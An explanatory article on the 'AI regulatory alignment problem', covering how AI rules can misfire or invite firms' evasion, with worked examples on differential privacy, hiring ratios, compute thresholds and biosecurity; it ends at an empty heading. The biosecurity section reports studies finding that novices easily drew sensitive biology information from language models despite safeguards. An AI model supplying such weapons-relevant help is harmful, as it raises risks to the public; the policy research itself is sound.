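# The AI regulatory alignment problem: how rules can create incentives to evade them

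## What the AI regulatory alignment problem is

The AI regulatory alignment problem is the gap between what a society wants from a rule about artificial intelligence and what the rule requires or causes. The term also covers conflicts among the society's goals. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford University, introduced the term in 2023, when several United States senators wanted AI developers to apply for licences.

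A privacy rule shows how the gap can open. Suppose a law tells firms that train AI on personal data to use differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to whatever a firm computes from the data, so that the results reveal little about any one person. How little depends on two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), which the firm's engineers choose. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and a program M that computes results from either. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

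Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, adding a person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so an observer can infer almost nothing about that person. With ε at 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. A firm that picks the looser setting still uses differential privacy, so it complies with a law that names no values, even though its customers gain almost no guaranteed protection. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) call a requirement to use differential privacy without guidance on the settings "mathematical window dressing". They cite a 2017 *Wired* report on shortcomings in Apple's use of the method.

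### Origin

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for AI safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced systems. Senator Lindsey Graham backed a licensing agency at the hearing. In July Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a commission with licensing powers over dominant technology platforms. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that combined licensing, registration, audits and public disclosure.

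On 15 November 2023 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published the group's response as a short policy brief. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) warned that hurried proposals could "distract, fail, or backfire". The full 85-page argument appeared in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. Its eleven authors include Neel Guha, then studying law and computer science, and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs a research laboratory on regulation.

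Guha and colleagues caution against heavy rules while the government knows little about the risks, but they do not oppose regulation itself. They would start with incident reporting (a duty or channel to report harms and near misses) and outside audits under government oversight. They argue that only a few private firms know how their systems fail, and that a legislature that depends on those firms for its facts will almost certainly write poorly targeted rules.

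### From value to objective to behaviour

The name borrows the term "alignment" from AI research. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) splits the alignment of AI into a normative problem, specifying how AI systems should act, and a technical one, ensuring that they comply. Guha and colleagues describe three steps: people hold a value, they translate it into an objective for the system, and the system then behaves in some way. In their version of a well-known parable, a chief executive who cares about productivity notices a shortage of paperclips and orders a very powerful AI system to make as many as possible. The system kills everyone, including the chief executive, for raw material. The objective was a poor stand-in for the value, and the system's behaviour was disastrous for productivity. Researchers call the link between value and objective "outer" alignment, and the link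 between objective and behaviour "inner" alignment.

Regulation follows the same steps. The value is the public good at stake, the objective is what the legal text requires, and the behaviour is what firms do in response. *AI Regulation*, an earlier draft of the article, traces these steps for several harms in a table. In the privacy example, the value is privacy, the objective is a duty to use differential privacy, and the behaviour is that firms choose loose settings and mine personal data aggressively. In the safety example, the behaviour is that would-be makers of bioweapons get round restrictions on large language models.

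The analogy is imperfect because engineers build the system that receives their objective and can retrain it, whereas a legislature regulates firms it did not build. A firm already aims to make a profit, and it has lawyers who can study the rule before it takes effect. Its managers may understand what the legislature wanted and still find it cheaper to do something else, so a drafter has to think about incentives as well as wording.

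A *regulatory mismatch*, also called "vertical misalignment", occurs when a rule's objective, or the behaviour it produces, fails to serve the value behind it. The idea is older than AI policy. In 1982 Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote about regulators who fail to match the tool to the problem.

Some mismatches are in the objective itself. For example, if a government wants more companies to enter the AI market, restricting access to computing power works against that aim, and a subsidy would fit better. Other mismatches appear only once firms respond to a rule. Under guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, selecting a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the majority group's rate is evidence of discrimination on its face. An employer that hires 50 of every 100 majority applicants would meet that standard by hiring 40 of every 100 from the protected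 group. Guha and colleagues report that many companies have turned this guidance into a target for their hiring algorithms, commonly by discarding data that correlate strongly with protected characteristics. If the discarded data were the best predictor of job performance, the algorithm meets the target but judges applicants less accurately. The 2023 brief adds that a strict algorithmic version of the 80 per cent rule can resemble a quota, which American discrimination law disfavours.

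A rule can also serve its own purpose well but undermine another. This is a *value conflict*, or "horizontal misalignment", in which no rule can fully satisfy two regulatory goals at once. The paper's main example is the conflict between protecting privacy and detecting bias. An agency needs to know people's race to find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, but the principle of data minimisation requires it to collect as little personal information as possible. The Privacy Act of 1974 binds US federal agencies to that principle. When a later presidential order required agencies to assess racial disparities in their work, 21 of 25 reported data problems that hindered them.

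Differential privacy runs into the same conflict. A regulator could close the loophole by fixing ε at a low value, but firms would then add more noise, which distorts the figures for small groups most and can hide racial disparities. *AI Regulation* lists this effect in its table. Because loose settings create a mismatch and strict ones create a value conflict, someone has to choose a number in between. That choice is a judgement about how much privacy is worth, even if it looks technical.

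### Whether anyone can comply

A rule may target the right problem and still require something that developers or officials cannot do. Guha and colleagues therefore centre their analysis on compliance, asking whether it is possible and whether it would reduce the harm at a feasible cost.

*Technical feasibility* concerns whether the methods needed for compliance exist, and whether experts agree on them. In 2024, for example, there was heavy dispute over whether developers could reliably watermark AI-generated text, that is, mark it with a hidden signature. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and researchers have proved that some of them cannot hold at the same time except in special cases. Even a method that works may have drawbacks, for example when a demand for explanations pushes a developer towards a less accurate model. A law that required every AI system to explain every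 prediction would face all of these obstacles.

*Institutional feasibility* concerns whether the government has the staff, powers and organisation to run and enforce the rule. The authors saw no US agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems, and noted that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. If private auditors do the work instead, somebody must still make sure that they are independent and that their findings are accurate.

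A proposal can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Listing the AI systems an agency uses requires no new science, yet Guha and colleagues report that even having to file such lists strained federal agencies.

### Four instruments

Most proposals for regulating AI rely on disclosure, registration, licensing, auditing or some combination of these. The table defines each one and lists the design features Guha and colleagues assign to it, with one of their examples.

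| Instrument | What it is | Is the information public? | Does government review or approve? | Does the duty apply before release? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A duty to give information to the public | Yes | No | No | Executive Order 13,960, under which US agencies publish lists of their AI uses |
| Registration | A duty to give information to the government about a model or developer, usually before the activity starts | No | Limited | Yes | The EU AI Act's database of systems in high-risk areas |
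| Licensing | A ban on an activity unless the government has approved it | Maybe | Yes | Yes | The Warren–Graham bill of 2023 |
| Audit | A check, by someone other than the team responsible, that a system or developer meets a stated standard | No | Yes | No | New York City's Local Law 144, on bias in hiring tools |

The authors call these classifications approximate, and the entries for audits are the most debatable. The authors recommend private audits under public oversight, but "government review" better describes an inspection by a public agency. The 2023 brief also allows for audits both before and after release.

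In practice the categories overlap. A register becomes a form of disclosure once the government publishes it. A duty to publish a model's scores on particular tests works much like an audit, and if an agency must review an audit before the model is released, the developer in effect needs a licence. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each product before approving it, so its registration is in effect a licence. The three features in the table are therefore a better basis for judging a bill than the label the bill uses.

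### Compute thresholds and evasion

Any regulatory instrument needs a *trigger*, the test that decides whether a model or developer falls under the rule. A common trigger is based on *training compute*, the total number of operations used to train a model. These are counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A *compute threshold* is a trigger set at a stated amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in current laws.

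Drafters need to distinguish the total number of operations used in training from a computer's speed, because a rule that confused the two would cover machines instead of models. "FLOPS", with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed, and the law review article expands the abbreviation that way even when discussing training thresholds. A computing cluster that sustains 10^19 operations per second passes a total of 10^25 FLOP after about twelve days and 10^26 after nearly four months.

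A fixed threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it. The 2023 brief warns of "incentives for strategic evasion", and Guha and colleagues give the example of a developer that builds several models under the threshold and combines their outputs. *Strategic evasion* is any step that reduces a firm's legal duties without reducing the risk the rule targets. A firm that drops a dangerous project because of the rule is not evading it, since the rule has reduced the risk as intended.

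Evasion in this broad sense can be lawful or unlawful. In lawful evasion, or *avoidance*, a firm redesigns, relabels or relocates a product. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the example of Chrysler, which designed a small vehicle of the 2001 model year to count as a light truck, a category with less burdensome environmental requirements than passenger cars. Unlawful evasion, or *concealment*, consists of false or missing reports, such as a developer's understatement of its training compute. The two require different remedies. To stop avoidance, a legislature has to rewrite the rule, because no court will punish a firm for obeying it. Redrafting alone will not stop a firm that is willing to lie, so concealment calls for inspections and penalties.

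Legal writers, including Yew and colleagues, often use "evasion" only for unlawful ways of avoiding a rule. Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but runs against its intent and is more advantageous than full compliance. Avoision is thus one part of what the Stanford group calls strategic evasion, and the part that careful drafting is most likely to prevent.

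### What the framework leaves out

Guha and colleagues set aside political feasibility, meaning whether Congress could pass a law and whether regulators could work within political constraints. They acknowledge that this omission is important, because real rules often come from attempts to get something useful, if imperfect, through a difficult process. The omission also affects how to read their findings, because almost any bill will show a mismatch somewhere when measured against an ideal rule, while a legislator usually has to choose between a flawed bill and the existing law. A mismatch is a reason to compare those two options, but it doesn't settle which is better.

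The framework also has no method for weighing one value against another. It can show a drafter that protecting privacy conflicts with detecting bias, but the authors concede that in many instances it "raises more questions than it answers". The article does not examine every regulatory instrument either. It leaves out a tax on computing, for example, though the authors think their analysis would extend to one.

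Most of the article concerns the United States, although the authors expect the framework to apply elsewhere. The definitions apply easily to other countries, but some of the conclusions depend more on American institutions. For example, the authors advise against a single new AI regulator partly because at least eight federal agencies already have authority over some use of AI. That argument is weaker in countries where fewer agencies have such authority.

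## Checking that a rule fits the harm

Before choosing an instrument or a threshold, a drafter needs to know whether a rule about AI would reduce the harm at all. Five questions help to settle that, in this order:

1. What harm should the rule reduce?
2. How much does AI add to that harm, compared with the means people already have?
3. What will firms and others do once the rule is in force?
4. Would a rule that is not specific to AI work better?
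5. Which other goal suffers if everyone complies?

The harm has to be stated specifically. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds of harm that people cite as reasons to regulate AI, from faulty computer code to a pandemic, and a bill to make AI "trustworthy" could be aimed at any of them. They advise policymakers to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI. That question is better treated as two (2 and 4 above), because AI can greatly increase a harm that is still easier to stop at some other point. The debate about biological weapons depends on this distinction.

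### Chatbots and biological weapons

In June 2023, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew wide press coverage and added to calls for restrictions on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three small groups without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, said that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders, and suggested hiring a contract laboratory for the skilled work.

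The exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added, because no comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine and nobody did laboratory work. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise without detailed records and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert in causing a pandemic.

Guha and colleagues roughly compared the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia. The passages include the same four viruses, the concern that someone could make a lethal virus from synthetic DNA, and a remark that countries apply export controls on biological agents unevenly. The researchers judged the two sets of pointers "substantially similar". If that is right, a rule against large language models would remove little of the danger.

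However, their comparison matches only topics, and a would-be attacker needs more than a list of topics. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about. But Sandbrink considered it an open question whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such subjects better than search engines did.

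On the fourth question, Guha and colleagues favour controls on laboratories and materials. Making biological weapons is already illegal, so they propose that governments audit contract laboratories for pathogens and investigate DNA suppliers outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders. They reason that laboratories able to make pathogens are easier to control than open models, which were likely to spread faster. Restrictions on large open models would also leave attackers free to use smaller or proprietary ones.

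Soice and colleagues agree about the materials, and want screening for all synthetic DNA and for the samples that customers send to contract laboratories. But they also want controls on the models, including outside evaluation before release and the removal of the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimate that these papers make up less than 1 per cent of the publications in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research.

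The strength of the argument for controlling materials instead of models depends on how much AI helps with each step of an attack. To use invented figures, suppose an attacker must learn a method, obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work, with independent chances of success of 20, 50 and 10 per cent. The overall chance is 1 per cent. A chatbot that doubles the first figure raises the total to 2 per cent. If DNA screening then cuts the second figure to 10 per cent, the total drops to 0.4 per cent, which is lower than before the chatbot existed. But if the chatbot also triples the chance of success in the laboratory, the total rises to 1.2 per cent, above the original 1 per cent.

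### What studies in 2025 and 2026 found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

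That result is consistent with the Wikipedia comparison but is weak evidence for it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent when they planned the trial. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also gave participants a stocked laboratory, so the trial did not test the step that DNA screening is meant to block.

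Language models helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

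The gap between the two studies has at least two possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice, or the models of 2025 may have given bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND presented evidence for the second explanation from the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the assembly of DNA, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with language models had chosen the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, a rate of 21 per cent. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41 per cent.

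Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Only a new trial could show how much better novices would do with these models. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection.

Developers' own assessments support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic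 was assessing its own products, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger to regulators.

Guha and colleagues' argument therefore holds only in part. A drafter can no longer assume that a language model offers little beyond what Wikipedia does. The evidence against that assumption is strong for tasks on a computer and suggestive for laboratory work. The case for controlling laboratories and DNA suppliers has become stronger, because the more a novice can learn from a chatbot, the more prevention depends on controlling the steps that require physical materials. But it is now a case for using those controls alongside safeguards on models rather than in place of them.

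Those safeguards can also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A law requiring the original filters would have delayed that correction.

### The 80 per cent rule in hiring

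In hiring, the harm is that employers unfairly exclude members of protected groups. Employers did this long before they used algorithms, but Guha and colleagues suggest that an algorithm makes it harder to prove, because a rejected applicant can question a recruiter more easily than a piece of software. The federal 80 per cent guideline offers a simple numerical check:

selection ratio = (share of protected-group applicants hired) ÷ (share of majority applicants hired).

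The guideline's cut-off is 0.8. An employer with 100 posts might have 200 applicants, 100 from the majority group and 100 from a protected group. Sixty of the majority applicants and 40 of the protected-group applicants hold a certificate in the relevant skill. Ninety per cent of certificate holders would do the job well, compared with 30 per cent of the other applicants. An algorithm that selects on the certificate would hire all 100 holders, and the ratio of the protected group's hiring rate to the majority's would be 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

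The software vendor can raise the ratio by deleting the certificate from the data, on the grounds that it correlates with group membership. If nothing else in the data predicts performance, the algorithm then chooses more or less at random and hires about 50 people from each group.

| Expected result | With the certificate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants hired | 60 | 50 |
| Protected-group applicants hired | 40 | 50 |
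| Selection ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| New employees who do the job well | 90 | 60 |
| Protected-group certificate holders hired | 40 | 20 |

The employer now meets the guideline but has 30 fewer capable employees. Half of the protected-group applicants who hold the certificate have also lost jobs they would otherwise have had. The example is extreme, since a real dataset would usually contain other useful information. Deleting the certificate can be the right response if it does not predict performance, because selecting on it would then be an unjustified barrier and removing it would not make the employer's hires less capable. The ratio is the same in both situations, so a regulator also needs to know how well the algorithm predicts performance before and after the change.

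American discrimination law already considers more than the ratio. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate objective, and the applicant must then prove that a less discriminatory practice would serve it equally well. In the example, a short practical test might predict performance as well as the certificate does, with a smaller gap between the groups. Guha and colleagues point out that applicants will struggle to prove this about an algorithm, because the firm holds the data and can claim trade secrecy. They suggest that the demand for AI audits partly reflects this older problem with the burden of proof. New York City's hiring law responds to that demand by requiring a test based on the ratio. A legislature could address the burden of proof directly by requiring employers to document the alternatives they considered, whether software or people make the selection.

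### Differential privacy and the detection of bias

To close the loophole in a differential-privacy rule, a drafter has to specify a value for ε, the main privacy setting, and so has to know how much each value reduces the accuracy of the published data. Suppose an agency publishes the number of people in each racial group whose applications for a benefit it approved. One person's record can change a count by at most one, and a standard method protects that person by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε to each count. The agency received 4,000 applications from the largest group and approved 70 per cent. It received 40 from a small group and approved half. The true selection ratio, which is the small group's approval rate divided by the largest group's, is 50 ÷ 70, or 0.71.

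| ε | Most that one person's record can multiply the probability of a result | Typical error in a count | Typical error in the small group's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14 people | 35 percentage points |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 people | 3.5 percentage points |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.14 people | 0.35 percentage points |

At the strictest setting, the published figures could easily make the agency appear to favour the small group. For the largest group, the same noise amounts to about a third of a percentage point. At the loosest setting, the disparity is clear, but the guarantee gives each applicant almost no protection.

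An ε of 1 looks like a reasonable compromise for this table, but an agency publishes many tables. Under the basic rule for combining releases, their values of ε add up. A hundred statistics about the same people, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 10, which is a much weaker guarantee. A rule that limits ε only for each release therefore allows almost as much privacy loss as a rule with no limit. The drafter has to cap the total for a dataset over a stated period, or name a body that will.

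Differential privacy protects records that an agency already holds, so even a well-chosen ε does not remove the conflict between protecting privacy and detecting bias. The conflict often begins earlier, when the agency decides whether to record applicants' race. Guha and colleagues call it the "privacy-bias tradeoff", and it hindered most federal agencies' equity assessments. An audit rule can reproduce the problem if it rewards developers for holding as little personal data as possible but also requires them to test for bias. A legislature that wants both privacy and bias testing has to decide who may collect data on race, for what purpose and for how long.

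### When a partial rule is worth having

A drafter who asks the fourth question can end up rejecting every AI rule in favour of a better general one that never passes. Guha and colleagues observe, for example, that a tax on energy-intensive AI computing is a poor way to reduce carbon emissions, because a general carbon tax would cover every source. Their economic reasoning is sound, but a legislature that has repeatedly refused a carbon tax is in practice choosing between a tax on AI computing and no tax.

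Suppose a general tax would cut emissions by 100 units but has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while an AI tax would cut them by 8 units and has a 90 per cent chance. The expected cuts are 5 and 7.2 units, so a campaign that can fight for only one should choose the AI tax. If some computing moved to untaxed countries and the AI tax cut emissions by only 5 units, its expected cut would be 4.5 units and the general tax would be the better choice. A partial rule is therefore easier to justify when the harm cannot move elsewhere.

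In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a broader case for regulating AI as a technology. They argue that passing a separate law for each risk may be too difficult or leave gaps, and that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose system. They also expect early AI rules to make later ones easier to pass, since legislators can amend an existing law instead of writing a new one. But early rules could also make later ones harder to pass, if legislators adopt a partial rule and consider the problem solved. The stronger effect probably varies by issue, and Arbel and colleagues don't measure it.

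Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which six of the Stanford group's eleven authors also worked on. They suggest that regulators could deal with some AI risks without new AI-specific powers, and that a review of regulators' existing powers would show where gaps remain. They also accept modelling and historical comparison as evidence, so a legislature need not wait for a catastrophe before it acts.

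A partial rule looks justified for biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biology research. Anthropic stepped in voluntarily, and Gounder points to gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules on dangerous research. While those gaps remain, a duty on developers to maintain safeguards protects against some of the harm that better controls on materials would prevent. A drafter could require a review of that duty once DNA screening becomes universal, so that it does not burden legitimate research longer than necessary.

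## Choosing which models and developers a rule covers

A legislature that wants AI developers to maintain safeguards against biological misuse needs a test for which developers the duty covers. A test that is too broad burdens firms whose models pose no such danger, while one that is too narrow leaves out dangerous models. Drafters can choose from four kinds of test.

| Trigger | What it captures | Who can measure it, and when | Cost of checking | Likely errors |
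|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that took a very large amount of calculation to train | The developer, before training starts; a data-centre operator can check | Low, because the estimate needs only a few figures | Misses small models with dangerous abilities; covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper |
| Measured capability | Models that can do dangerous things, or that rival the best models, in tests | Developers or outside testers, mostly after training | High, because testers need expertise and access to the model | Misses abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
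| Area of use | Systems that people use for sensitive purposes, such as hiring | The organisation that uses the system, once it has chosen a purpose | Low for one system, high across an economy | Covers trivial uses; misses dangers that arise during development |
| Features of the company | Developers with large revenues or research budgets | The company's accountants, every year | Low, once the law defines AI revenue or research | Misses small developers with capable models |

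### Estimating training compute

For the kind of model behind chatbots, a short formula gives a good estimate of the compute in the main training run, which engineers call pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

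Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result is 4 per cent below a threshold of 10^26. The developer then uses 10 per cent more compute for post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. This brings the total to about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

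So the law has to specify whether post-training counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended leaving it out because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, then usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly and each would have to measure the total again. The share soon grew, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total. California's law counts post-training, and the preamble to the EU AI Act also counts the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

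A second method estimates training compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of that time they were doing useful work. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need about 51 weeks to pre-train the 400-billion-parameter model, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A data-centre operator can do this calculation without seeing the model or its data, so a regulator can use it to check the developer's figure.

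Neither method settles what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the same work twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning from its users, since all the computing used to run it might then count as training. Two states with the same threshold could cover different models if they answered these questions differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard. They are meant to limit gaming, keep results consistent across companies and avoid discouraging developers from reducing risk, as a rule might if extra safety training pushed a model over the threshold.

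### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable current measure for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it cheaply and, because large runs are expensive and need planning, can estimate it before training begins. A rule can therefore require protection against theft while the model is still in training. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below a rule's threshold also gets a less capable model.

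They treat compute as a rough proxy for risk. More compute generally reduces a model's prediction errors, which generally makes the model more capable, and greater capability generally means more risk, but each of these links is loose. They conclude that a compute threshold should trigger only inexpensive duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which costlier safeguards the developer needs, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

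A compute threshold can serve as a first filter that reduces the cost of testing models for danger. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and testing each model costs $1 million. If the threshold selects 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, testing costs $50 million instead of $1 billion, but two dangerous models go untested. The argument for the filter weakens if the real number of missed models is higher than in this invented example. The EU's Digital Services Act already selects companies in a similar way, by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

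Compute also roughly indicates a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few start-ups or universities could pay the larger sum in 2024. But Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $7 million after about seven years, and a fixed threshold would reach much smaller developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

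A general threshold can also be far too high for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. They are unsure whether any compute threshold suits such tools, because data quality matters much more to what the tools can do. A drafter worried about biological weapons would need a separate test for these tools.

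### Measured capability

A trigger based on what a model can do is more closely tied to the harm a rule is meant to prevent. It might cover any model that, in a controlled test, substantially helps a novice plan the production of a known pathogen. But the test requires a working model, and by then the developer has already made the decisions about security during training that regulators might want to influence. Tests designed for one generation of models can also become too easy for the next.

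A capability trigger can discourage the testing it relies on. If discovering a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a "quite perverse" incentive. A legislature can remove that incentive by requiring certain developers to test their models, whatever the results. It then needs a different trigger to select those developers, which is the main reason to apply a compute or company trigger first and a capability trigger second.

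A drafter who does use capability has to choose between a fixed standard and a comparison with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a comparison: it counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). This definition keeps up with progress without amendment, but it ranks models and does not measure how dangerous they are. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 might no longer count as frontier in 2028, when better models are in wide use, even though it would be just as dangerous.

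A comparison therefore suits a rule meant to alert the government early to new abilities, while a rule against a specific danger needs a fixed standard. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks in question and update it regularly. That plan depends on the federal centre having reliable tests for each of those capabilities.

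### Area of use

For some harms, a model's size and ability hardly matter. An employer can discriminate with a simple scoring program that took almost no compute to train, while another uses one of the most powerful models only to write advertisements. Heim and Koessler accept that rules on discrimination in hiring, education and public services should depend largely on how people use a system.

Deciding how much of an activity counts is difficult. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, other than small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments. It applied to systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision also included small choices that lead up to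 a larger one. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to draft a job description with a chatbot, or to advertise the job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Limiting the bill to systems that select or reject applicants would have solved part of that problem, but it would also have given employers a reason to describe their software as merely advisory.

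A trigger based on use also fails for biological weapons, because someone planning an attack will not file an impact assessment. Ordinary users cannot detect a dangerous ability that a model acquired in training, and only the developer can test for it before release.

### Features of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. Their proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025, includes sample text for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

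They argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, even if each is far below a compute threshold. Duties on the company can deal with all of these dangers.

A company-based rule also doesn't need a definition of a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model can lead to disputes over which changes make a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer would instead report on all its models at regular intervals and disclose any major decision likely to make them substantially more capable or dangerous.

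They compare AI developers to banks, many of which American law regulates by size. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine does not usually change after it leaves the factory. They also expect legislators to find company spending easier to follow than training methods, and a spending threshold to need fewer updates.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms develop leading models that such a split would be obvious.

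A more serious weakness is that the threshold can miss small developers with capable models. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, the final training run for a 10^26 model costs about $70 million. Even if staff and experiments brought the total to five times that, the developer would spend $350 million, about a third of the proposed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leaders, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. A trigger based on revenue alone would miss a laboratory that spends years and billions of dollars on a model before it sells anything.

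Revenue and spending are better indicators of what a developer can afford than of how dangerous its models are, so they make sense as a condition for expensive duties such as annual audits. A legislature has less reason to exempt a small company from an inexpensive duty, such as incident reporting, if the company's model has crossed a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed design, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the rule. This would cover small developers but bring back the difficulties of counting compute.

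### Triggers in EU, California and New York law

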